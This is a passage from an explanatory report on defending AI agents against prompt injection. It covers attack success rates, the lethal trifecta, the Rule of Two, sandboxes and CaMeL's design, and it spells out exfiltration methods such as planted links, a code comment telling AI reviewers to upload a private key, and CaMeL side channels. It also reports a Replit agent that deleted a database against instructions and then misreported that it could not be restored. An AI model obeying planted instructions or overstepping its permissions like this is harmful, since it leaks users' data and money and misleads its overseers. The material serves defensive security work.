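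A test can therefore show that a defence is broken but never that it is robust, only that capable people tried hard to break it and failed. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they block unsophisticated attacks, and most injections found on the open web are unsophisticated. The twelve defences all work on the model or the text going into and out of it, so the result does not necessarily apply to architectures that restrict the agent's actions.

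### When more training attacks made agents weaker

Training on a fixed set of attacks generalises badly, and He and colleagues found that a larger set can leave a model more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks than a smaller one does. They used two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-4B on each collection separately, and tested both versions against three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5 percent of cases and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 percent.

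The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four such comparisons, but the evidence is limited. There were only 40 test cases, so the headline result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks each. Two of those three used Llama-3.1-8B, for which the collections were almost the same size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than an ordinary mix of tasks would give. The experiment also compares the two training sets only with each other, so it does not show that training on attacks is worse than no training.

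The explanation He and colleagues offer is that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it rewords that trick thousands of times, and the agent learns to resist one trick. Their own tool gives the attack writer an extra reward,

$$r_{\mathrm{cov}}=\Phi\cdot(1-\mathrm{ES}),$$

where $\Phi$ is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not, and ES measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the strategies already in the collection explain the new attack. A reworded copy therefore earns almost nothing. This tool collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the others, and the same retraining brought the worst-case rate down to 20 percent. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied, and a vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks means little without some account of how different they were.

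The full method also trains the agent to check, before each tool call, that the call serves a goal the user authorised. After this training, attackers making about 250 attempts per case succeeded in at most 10 percent of the 40 cases on three models. The agents stayed about as useful as before. The attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger model might succeed more often. The check would miss the printing firm's false account number, because the user did authorise the payment.

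### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another, and repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results for coding agents, while The Decoder attributes them to a benchmark of "very strong" attacks by the security company Gray Swan.

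If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.047$, this gives 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The measured figures are lower because 4.7 percent is an average over cases that differ in difficulty. Repetition quickly breaks the easy cases, and further attempts on them add nothing to the total, while the hard cases go on resisting. In general, if $P$ is the chance of success per attempt and varies from case to case, then

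$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-P)^k\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)^k.$$

A made-up example comes close to the measured numbers. Suppose that 63 percent of cases give way with probability 7.5 percent per attempt and that the rest never do:

| Attempts | Measured | All cases alike, at 4.7% | 63% of cases at 7.5%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
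| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Many other mixtures would fit three data points equally well, including some in which the attack succeeds in the remaining cases on the thousandth attempt. Attempts may also resemble one another, so that one failure makes the next more likely. An attacker who learns from failures has the opposite effect.

The shortfall from 99 percent therefore gives the company no reassurance, because it means that some situations are safer than the average suggests and others much less safe. The company does not know which kind its invoice mailbox is, but an attacker can find out by sending an email. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence like this reduces incidents but does not bound them.

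### What newer models achieve

Figures like these appear in system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with new models. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, all 200 attempts to fool the model in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. A single figure for the model would leave out most of this variation across environments, numbers of attempts and safeguards.

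The safeguards made a much bigger difference in the browser. VentureBeat reports that attacks against Opus 4.8, from May 2026, succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without them and 0.5 percent with them. A company that buys access to the model and builds its own harness should check which rate applies to what it is buying.

Anthropic released Opus 5 two months later, with a *System Card* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the model's results on a benchmark of indirect injections. Attackers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with fifteen, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved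 browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser test scenarios.

Anthropic's lead over its competitors is large, but it also helped develop the benchmark, with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to the best possible score, so the 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and the 33.6 percent for Opus 4.5 come from different tests and do not measure progress between the two. Developers' own system cards are even harder to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks through connectors and reports a score in which higher is better.

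A result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a true success rate above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent would still produce no successes at least one time in twenty. The scenarios are not a random sample, and attackers will not limit themselves to them.

Even so, this is real progress. Opus 5 was about ten times as hard to fool within fifteen attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol, and choosing a more resistant model is one of the easiest improvements a company can make. For the office assistant, crude instructions hidden in web pages and emails would nearly always fail. An attacker would also have to do the work of developing a good attack instead of copying an old one.

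The remaining risk depends on the number of attempts as well as the attacker's skill. If an attack works 0.2 percent of the time and somebody sends it once to each of 10,000 companies, the expected number of successes is 20, however similar the attempts are. Anthropic measured a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS describes even that as a meaningful risk. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded the problem may never be fully solved.

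## Limit what a fooled agent could do

A fooled agent can do only the damage its tools and permissions allow, however good the attack. The designer therefore starts with the harms the company wants to rule out and works back to the tools and permissions each one requires. Most of what could go wrong is one of four harms: data leaves the company, money goes to the wrong person, records disappear, or an attacker's code runs on a company machine.

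An agent can leak customer data only if it can both read the data and send something to a place the attacker can see, so removing either power prevents the leak. Stealing money takes only a payment tool, and destroying records takes only permission to change them. Running an attacker's code takes a tool that executes commands or installs software, and such a tool can often give the agent all the other powers. The office assistant doesn't need one, so the company can remove it if the harness came with it. But the company can't take the payment tool away from an assistant meant to pay invoices, so it has to restrict what the tool can do.

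OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can reach from its effective blast radius, the harm still possible with its controls in place. A related measure is the maximum completed effect, the worst outcome the agent can produce without an independent decision. If the assistant can pay any number of invoices of up to £5,000 each without asking, its maximum completed effect is the whole balance of the account.

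### The lethal trifecta

The best-known rule of this kind concerns leaks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate outward in a way that could carry the data

An attacker can use an agent to steal data only if the agent can access private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send data out. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that the task often requires one of the three. An agent that reviews a stranger's code has to read that code, so the designer must hide all secrets from it or switch off its network access.

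Outward communication includes mail, web requests, images and links, and it can also go through another agent. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in which a poisoned web page led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's files. Gemini then sent the data out through a browser subagent, a second agent it could call to visit websites. A single connector can also supply all three capabilities. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

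Willison lists fourteen earlier cases in commercial products, from April 2023 to February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route for outward communication. This is fairly good evidence that removing outward communication works even when the model is still as easy to fool. But these fixes blocked only routes that somebody had already found, and a user who connects another tool may open a new one.

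The office assistant has all three capabilities, since it reads email, looks up customers and sends mail. It is better to narrow its access to private data than to let it reply only to the sender, because an attacker who sent the email would receive the stolen data in the reply. While the assistant handles a customer's email, the lookup tool could return only that customer's record. A poisoned email could then extract only the sender's own data, provided the harness has established who the sender is.

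The trifecta doesn't cover wrongful changes. An assistant that only read and paid invoices would have little to leak, but it could still pay a thief. Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and welcomes a rule from Meta that tries to close it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session, meaning the period before it starts again with a fresh context:

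- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not work without a person's approval or another reliable check. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes the rule as a limit on Willison's three properties, but Meta's [B] and [C] cover more than his. The invoice-paying assistant reads email, has access to the company's bank account and moves money, so it has all three of Meta's properties even if it has nothing to leak.

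Meta illustrates the rule with an attacker who tries to make an email assistant forward the user's inbox. The designer can prevent this by admitting mail only from trusted senders, which leaves [BC], or by running the assistant in a test environment without real data, which leaves [AC]. The designer can also let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which leaves [AB].

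An agent with any two of the properties can still do harm. Meta's diagram had marked [AC] as safe, but Willison objected in an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that untrustworthy input and the power to change state could produce harmful results without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of the rule's developers replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter much to its user. That reply answers the objection, but designers now have to decide correctly which systems are sensitive. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user. Meta's example of an [AC] agent is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, and a fooled one could fill them with spam.

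The safety of a [BC] agent depends on its filter for trustworthy input. The printing firm is a trusted sender, so an email from its hijacked mailbox would pass. An agent can also do damage with no attacker present. According to Help Net Security, a programming assistant at Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. An [AB] assistant can neither pay nor send mail, but it can tell an employee that the printing firm has a new bank account, and the employee may send the payment there. Meta classes misinformation in an answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but this company would lose as much as if the assistant had made the payment itself.

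The rule that this one was modelled on was stricter in one respect. Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025) that the developers of the Chromium browser adopted a Rule of 2 in 2019. Their code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The unsafe language matters because it permits buffer overflows. A language model has much the same weakness with text, and an agent's designer cannot replace it with a safe one. If Chromium's rule were applied literally to agents, the model would always count as one of the two, so an agent could have untrusted input or high privilege but not both.

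The Rule of Two is best used as a quick screen. An agent that fails it needs supervision or a redesign, but one that passes may still be dangerous. Meta itself calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

### Least privilege and narrow credentials

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. Companies often give agents more than that because broad access is convenient. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to alter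 contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

A credential, such as a password or token, proves that a program has permission to do something. OpenAI advises against giving agents long-lived or shared credentials. In its scheme, an employee's request creates a task token that records who asked and for what purpose. The harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works only for a particular resource and action. This credential stays outside the context, so the model cannot reveal it.

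A short lifetime mainly limits the damage from a stolen credential. It does little against a fooled agent, which misuses a valid credential during the task it was issued for, so scope matters more in that case. If a credential permits a refund on only one order, an agent fooled by a poisoned email cannot use it to refund another. With a credential for the whole refund system, the agent could refund any order until the credential expired.

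Permission to use a system also doesn't include permission to do everything the system allows. In another of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. Renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A payment limit would not catch this, because the supplier and the amount are both within the agent's limits. The company would have to restrict the agent to invoices for existing orders, or send new commitments to a person.

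OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A refund limit belongs in the refund software, where it applies however the request arrives. If the limit is only in the system prompt, the model can ignore it, as the Replit assistant did when it was told to change nothing. The software also has to check permission on every call. In a second scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions it received at startup. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling component uses those permissions to reach account functions, and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

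### Separate agents for separate duties

A company can divide the work so that no single agent has every power. For example, the agent that reads email might be unable to make payments, which would be left to a second agent that sees no email. This resembles the old accounting practice of having one person approve a payment and another make it.

The division helps only if the agents don't automatically trust each other's output. In the procurement scenario, other agents relied on the procurement agent's output, so its compromise affected them too. A free-form message could still carry the attacker's text from the mail agent to the payment agent. If the mail agent can pass on only an invoice number, which the payment agent looks up in the company's own order system, an attacker has much less room to act. However, the payment agent then can't handle anything the order system doesn't record.

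### Sandboxes and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system or other software outside the agent restricts which files, programs and network connections the agent can use. Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code, because a general-purpose command can bypass the limits on individual tools. OpenAI points out that a harness doesn't necessarily include a sandbox, so the buyer should ask whether it does.

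UT Austin's slides compare four safeguards against one attack. In the attack, a user asks a programming agent to review a stranger's proposed change, and a comment in the code tells AI reviewers to upload the user's private key to an outside server.

- A checkpoint, which saves the files so that the user can restore them, does nothing, because restoring files does not retrieve a key that has left.
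- A permission prompt shows the command, which helps if the user reads it.
- A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, which lies outside the project's folder.
- A network sandbox lets it read the key but blocks the upload, because the server is not on the list of permitted destinations.

Either sandbox would stop this attack whether or not the comment had fooled the model. Using both still makes sense because sandboxes have flaws. Help Net Security describes one in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, where the agent's output could redefine the sandbox's boundary. In the programming tool Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment where commands ran, so that harmless commands on an approved list ran the attacker's code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking for approval. An agent must not be able to change the settings that confine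 it, and a list of approved commands is useful only if an attacker can't change what those commands do.

A list of permitted destinations has a similar weakness. In EchoLeak, the data left through an approved service, so the company should keep off the list any site that forwards requests or lets strangers read what others post. For its example travel assistant, Meta also suggests letting the agent open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never one it constructed itself. This prevents the agent from writing a secret into an address.

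The links must come from trusted sources, because an attacker who can plant links can learn data from which ones the agent opens. Suppose an attacker plants ten links on a page, one for each digit. A fooled agent could reveal an eight-digit customer number by opening the link for each digit in order, and the attacker would read the number from the server's log. Each choice among *n* planted links reveals up to $\log_2 n$ bits, even though the agent never writes an address itself.

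### What the company can undo

An agent can have more freedom with actions that the company can reverse. In UT Austin's slides, a programming agent can edit files inside its project without asking, because the user can see the changes and restore the old version. The agent must ask each time before it installs software or publishes code, and uploads to unlisted destinations are blocked.

If the assistant emails out the customer list, the company can apologise and change passwords, but it cannot undo the disclosure. OpenAI adds that requiring approval before sending does not undo the reading of sensitive data, which may still leave by another permitted path. So the company should limit what the assistant reads as well as what it sends.

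Reversing an action also requires a backup that the agent cannot delete and someone who notices the problem in time. Designers can sometimes provide that time by delaying the action. If the assistant schedules payments for the end of the day instead of sending them at once, staff have several hours to cancel a false one. Outgoing emails can likewise wait as drafts.

### What official bodies advise

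The five countries' joint guidance, published in May 2026, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out an assistant that pays invoices. Information Security Buzz reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also wants companies to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until standards and security tools improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the Centre as saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if a company cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

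In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. The summary is not official guidance. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists least privilege and sandboxing among the common themes. One commenter, the industry group M3AAWG, whose members include internet and email providers, said it was seeing agents with far too much access and too little containment.

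OWASP, a software security non-profit, published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June 2026. According to Help Net Security, it documents vulnerabilities and breaches in nearly every category of risk, whereas the previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats. OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten main risks for agents. It also uses the Replit case to argue that one team should handle both safety and security, because an attacker would exploit the same permissions that let a confused agent delete a database.

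### Narrowing the office assistant

The table applies these limits to the office assistant. The figures are examples.

| Tool | Harm it enables | Power removed or narrowed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Exposes private mail to a fooled agent | One conversation per session | No summaries of the whole inbox |
| Read web pages | Data out, through the addresses it requests | Listed sites only, without the user's logins | No research on unfamiliar firms |
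| Look up customers | Data out, or lost records if it can also edit | Read-only, one customer per session | No comparisons between customers and no corrections |
| Send mail | Data out, and fraud in the company's name | Replies to the current sender; other mail stays a draft | Staff send new messages themselves |
| Issue refunds | Money lost | Existing orders only, to the original payment method, up to £50 each | Staff handle larger refunds and closed cards |
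| Pay invoices | Money lost | Accounts on file only, with payment at the end of the day | New suppliers, changed accounts and urgent bills need a person |
| Display answers | Data out, through images and links | Plain text without outside images or active links | Staff open sources by hand |
| Run code, if included | Any of the above | Removed | No custom calculations on spreadsheets |

With these limits, the false account number in the printing firm's email does not lead to a payment, however the model responds to it. A dishonest customer could still talk the assistant into an undeserved £50 refund. The limit applies to each refund, so it does not cap the total unless the refund software also counts what it has already paid. A dishonest supplier with an account on file could still bill for goods it never delivered.

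Whether the assistant now satisfies the Rule of Two depends on whether its restricted payments still count as [C]. It still reads untrusted mail, reaches a sensitive system and moves money. But Meta treats sending mail only to trusted recipients as giving up [C], and paying only accounts on file is a similar restriction. This argument is weaker for refunds, because the customer who receives one may also have written the email that triggered it.

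## Keep outside text from choosing the actions

Narrower tools reduce the damage a fooled assistant can do, but the model that reads the mail still picks the next tool call. If an employee asks only for a summary of a customer's complaint, a sentence in the complaint may get the model to issue a £50 refund. An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls, and its data flow is the movement of values between them. Outside text cannot affect the control flow if the model sets it before reading any of that text, or never reads the text.

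Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, most of them built on this idea. Patterns that let outside text affect more of the agent's work can generally handle more tasks, but they also let an attacker influence more.

### The six patterns

The strictest design is the action-selector. The model reads the user's request, picks an action from a list the developer wrote in advance, and never sees the result. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point them to the page for changing a password. Text planted in the order record has no effect on the model because the model never reads it. An attacker who writes the request can trigger only the listed actions. This design works well for help desks, where the developer can foresee most requests, but it doesn't suit an assistant that has to read things and act on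 them.

Plan-then-execute allows tools that return outside text, but the model has to commit to a list of tool calls first. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A poisoned calendar entry can change the body of that email, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient. The pattern suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. The attacker can still influence every argument that the plan left open, which may be enough to cause harm if the tool is powerful. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant has committed only to finding and moving files, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

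Map-reduce is for large numbers of documents. A separate model call without tools reads each document and returns a tightly constrained answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software, or a second model that sees only the answers, then combines them. For example, if the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accountants, one model call per file decides whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can get a poisoned file included, but the file can't affect the decision on any other file, and the attacker could have achieved as much by uploading a fake invoice. Sorting, filtering and ranking fit this pattern.

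The dual-model design generalises map-reduce. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it for assistants that can act on private mail. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. After the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR1` and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then have `$VAR1` shown on the user's screen or inserted in a reply without reading the summary. The design suits extracting, summarising and drafting, but an attacker can still control the variable's contents.

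In code-then-execute, the pattern CaMeL uses, the privileged model writes a complete program instead of a list of steps. The program can call tools, pass text to quarantined models, and use loops and conditions, so it can handle more complicated tasks.

Context minimisation addresses the risk that the user's own request contains an attack. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the harness deletes the request from the context, so the model sees only the query's results when it writes its answer. The customer can still influence the query. In a post about the patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Willison adds that the results must not be able to contain any of the request's wording, or they could bring the injection back into the context.

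### Weaknesses in the ten case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications and, for most of them, state what an attacker could still do. The table gives the strongest design they consider for each.

| Application | Design | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Map-reduce or dual model | Get a malicious file moved or copied to the wrong place |
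| Database analyst | Code written without seeing the data, run in a sandbox | Leak data through the results and charts |
| Email and calendar assistant | Dual model | Tamper with a drafted reply |
| Customer service chatbot | List of permitted requests, with the customer's wording deleted afterwards | Disguise a request as a different one on the list |
| Booking assistant | Dual model or code-then-execute | Not stated, but a hotel could presumably inflate its own rating |
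| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Make one review praise a product in every category |
| Résumé screening | Map-reduce, with a dual model for summaries | Exaggerate the applicant's own experience |
| Medication leaflet chatbot | Shows passages from the leaflet only | Make it leave out relevant passages, such as contraindications |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | Symptoms in a fixed format, with the patient's wording deleted | Nothing through the format, though a patient can still lie |
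| Programming agent | Dual model that passes on only a formal description of outside code | Use whatever text the format allows |

Some of these weaknesses hardly matter. An applicant who exaggerates in a résumé can mislead a human reader too, and a dishonest review is a problem with or without a model. The email assistant is much more worrying, and it is the closest to the office assistant. A poisoned email can make the quarantined model hide sensitive data in its draft using invisible characters, or include instructions to the colleague who receives it. The privileged model then sends the draft without having read it. Without a further check on the reply, this design doesn't meet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' own rule about consequential actions.

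The programming agent shows that a safe format is hard to choose. The suggested format for describing outside code limits the names of methods (named operations in the code) to 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is short enough, since an inventive attacker could write a name that reads as an order to delete files. A yes-or-no answer or a number cannot contain such an order.

### How CaMeL pays an invoice

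The dual-model design protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw in his proposal. In their example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model plans correctly and has the quarantined model extract the address. If an attacker has planted a different address in the notes, the assistant follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

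CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' own system, adds an interpreter that keeps track of where values came from. For the request "pay the invoice from Acme", the privileged model might write this:

```
email = find_latest_email(sender="Acme", subject="invoice")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the amount and the account number",
    email,
    output_schema=Invoice
)
pay_invoice(
    supplier="Acme",
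    account=invoice.account,
    amount=invoice.amount
)
```

The work then goes as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email and never will.
2. The interpreter, which accepts only a small part of the Python language, runs the first line and fetches the email. It records that the value came from outside.
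3. The quarantined model reads the email and fills in the two fields of `Invoice`. The interpreter records that both depend on the email.
4. Before it makes the payment, the interpreter checks the company's policy. If the policy requires an account number from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the employee to approve it.

An instruction in the email to issue a refund has no effect on the choice of tools, even if the quarantined model is completely fooled, because the model can return only an amount and an account number, and the program contains no refund call. A false account number still reaches the fourth step, where only the policy can block it. The program would be safer if it took the account number from the company's supplier file and used the email only for the amount.

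The privileged model writes code for results it has not seen, so a developer must document the exact format of each tool's output. The arrangement can also protect privacy. Extracting a number from an email is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the company's own computers could do it, and the provider of the privileged model would never see the email.

### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and report that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence.

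Other researchers have measured much larger losses, as Choi and colleagues did with CaMeL's strictest version. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, and it completed 37.5 percent of them with each of two models. When they switched the policy checks off, it completed about twice as many. On these tasks, the loss came mainly from refusing to use outside values rather than from planning in advance. A company should therefore find out what its own policies would forbid before expecting a result close to 77 percent.

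Switching the checks off is a poor way to recover the lost tasks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so the fixed program should be enough to stop it. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions contains no payment to redirect. In the other 47, the program already includes what the attacker needs, as does a program that pays an invoice from an email, and only a check on the values can prevent the theft.

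Even the 97 were not entirely safe. One user task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so that the program would carry out any instructions in the file. This let outside text choose the actions again, and two attacks succeeded. The user had asked for this behavior, as would an employee who told the assistant to follow whatever instructions were in a supplier's email. The harness should reject a program in which text from a file or an email selects among all the tools.

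Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison notes that the DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden, as well as the risk that users who receive too many approval requests will start to accept everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

### Leaks through the program's structure

CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of information. A side channel is a route by which a secret gets out without anyone sending the secret itself. Garby and colleagues found two in CaMeL. The first is a version of a trick that dates from 1974. Suppose that the balance of an account is secret and that a program contains these lines:

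```
rich = True
poor = True
if balance > threshold:
    poor = False
if poor:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(recipient=outsider, body="Hello")
```

The interpreter marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the balance is above the threshold, `poor` becomes false and secret. The next branch does not run, so `rich` stays true and unmarked, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `poor` stays true and unmarked, `rich` becomes false, and no email goes out. In both cases the outsider learns whether the balance is high, although the program never sends the balance. The interpreter does not detect this leak because it marks a variable only when an assignment runs, and here the information comes from a skipped assignment.

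The other leak comes from the retry loop around the interpreter. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter tries again, and nothing tracks the information that reaches that code. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. An eight-digit customer number has $10^8$ possible values, and since $2^{27}>10^8$, 27 answers are enough to identify it.

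A stranger who can only plant text in an email can't add such lines to the program, so these leaks are less urgent for the office assistant than a false account number. They matter if the privileged model happens to write code like this, or if the person making the request is the attacker. They also mean CaMeL's protection falls short of the mathematical guarantee its design might suggest.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python and recommends a smaller language with limited loops and simple conditions. Garby and colleagues built a new language, along with a computer-checked proof about how information moves through its programs. In the banking tests, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay the bill described in a file whose contents the attacker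 had replaced. The agent had permission to trust the file, and the proof does not cover whether the bill was genuine.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

All of this assumes that the privileged model can foresee the steps. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often can't. In its example, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend, but its plan uses a web address that the service has since retired. An ordinary agent would read the error message, look up the new address and carry on, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call.

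Debugging is a harder case because each step depends on the result of the previous one, so nobody can write the full plan in advance. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. The first failure may be a simple counting error, or two parts of the program may be interfering with each other, and each needs a different repair. After the repair, the next test may fail for a new reason. The agent may also need permission to read a log file it could not have known about at the start.

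One reply is to include branches in the plan for different outcomes. Xiang and colleagues accept that this helps with a few predictable failures but point out that nobody can list every possible error. Branches also return some control to the attacker. If a program pays an invoice immediately when an email says it is overdue, and otherwise waits until the end of the month, the sender of the email can choose the payment date.

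The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because almost every step depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model writes a single plan with many branches, and a second model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. An attacker can't add a new action, but a fake button can make the second model choose a harmful branch already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026) presents a defence, but it leaves open how a planner that never sees the screen can recover from unexpected situations. It suggests training the planner for computer use instead of adding more contingencies to its prompt.

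Xiang and colleagues also object to fixed policies. By their summary, CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo requires, among other things, that the recipient come only from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain email address, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details are in the bill. But if the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the rule allows the payment even when the agent took the price from a poisoned web page, because it doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. This is a strong objection to using one rule for all payments, but a weaker one when a company can write separate rules for invoices, refunds and expenses.

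Xiang and colleagues propose letting the agent change its plan, but limiting what the model that approves the change can see. That model would receive the old plan and the proposed change in a fixed format, without the web page or error message that prompted it. They also suggest having a model write a small checking program before it sees any outside text. If the agent needs a company's quarterly revenue, for example, the program might accept only digits from one particular table cell. Xiang and colleagues admit that a system like this can't offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks unlikely to succeed and to make sophisticated ones require a lot of resources. This may be the best available option for an agent that debugs software, but a company has less reason to accept it for payments, where the steps are usually predictable.

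AgentDojo provides little evidence on this disagreement because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Its results therefore make fixed plans look more useful than they would be in less predictable work.

### AgentSys

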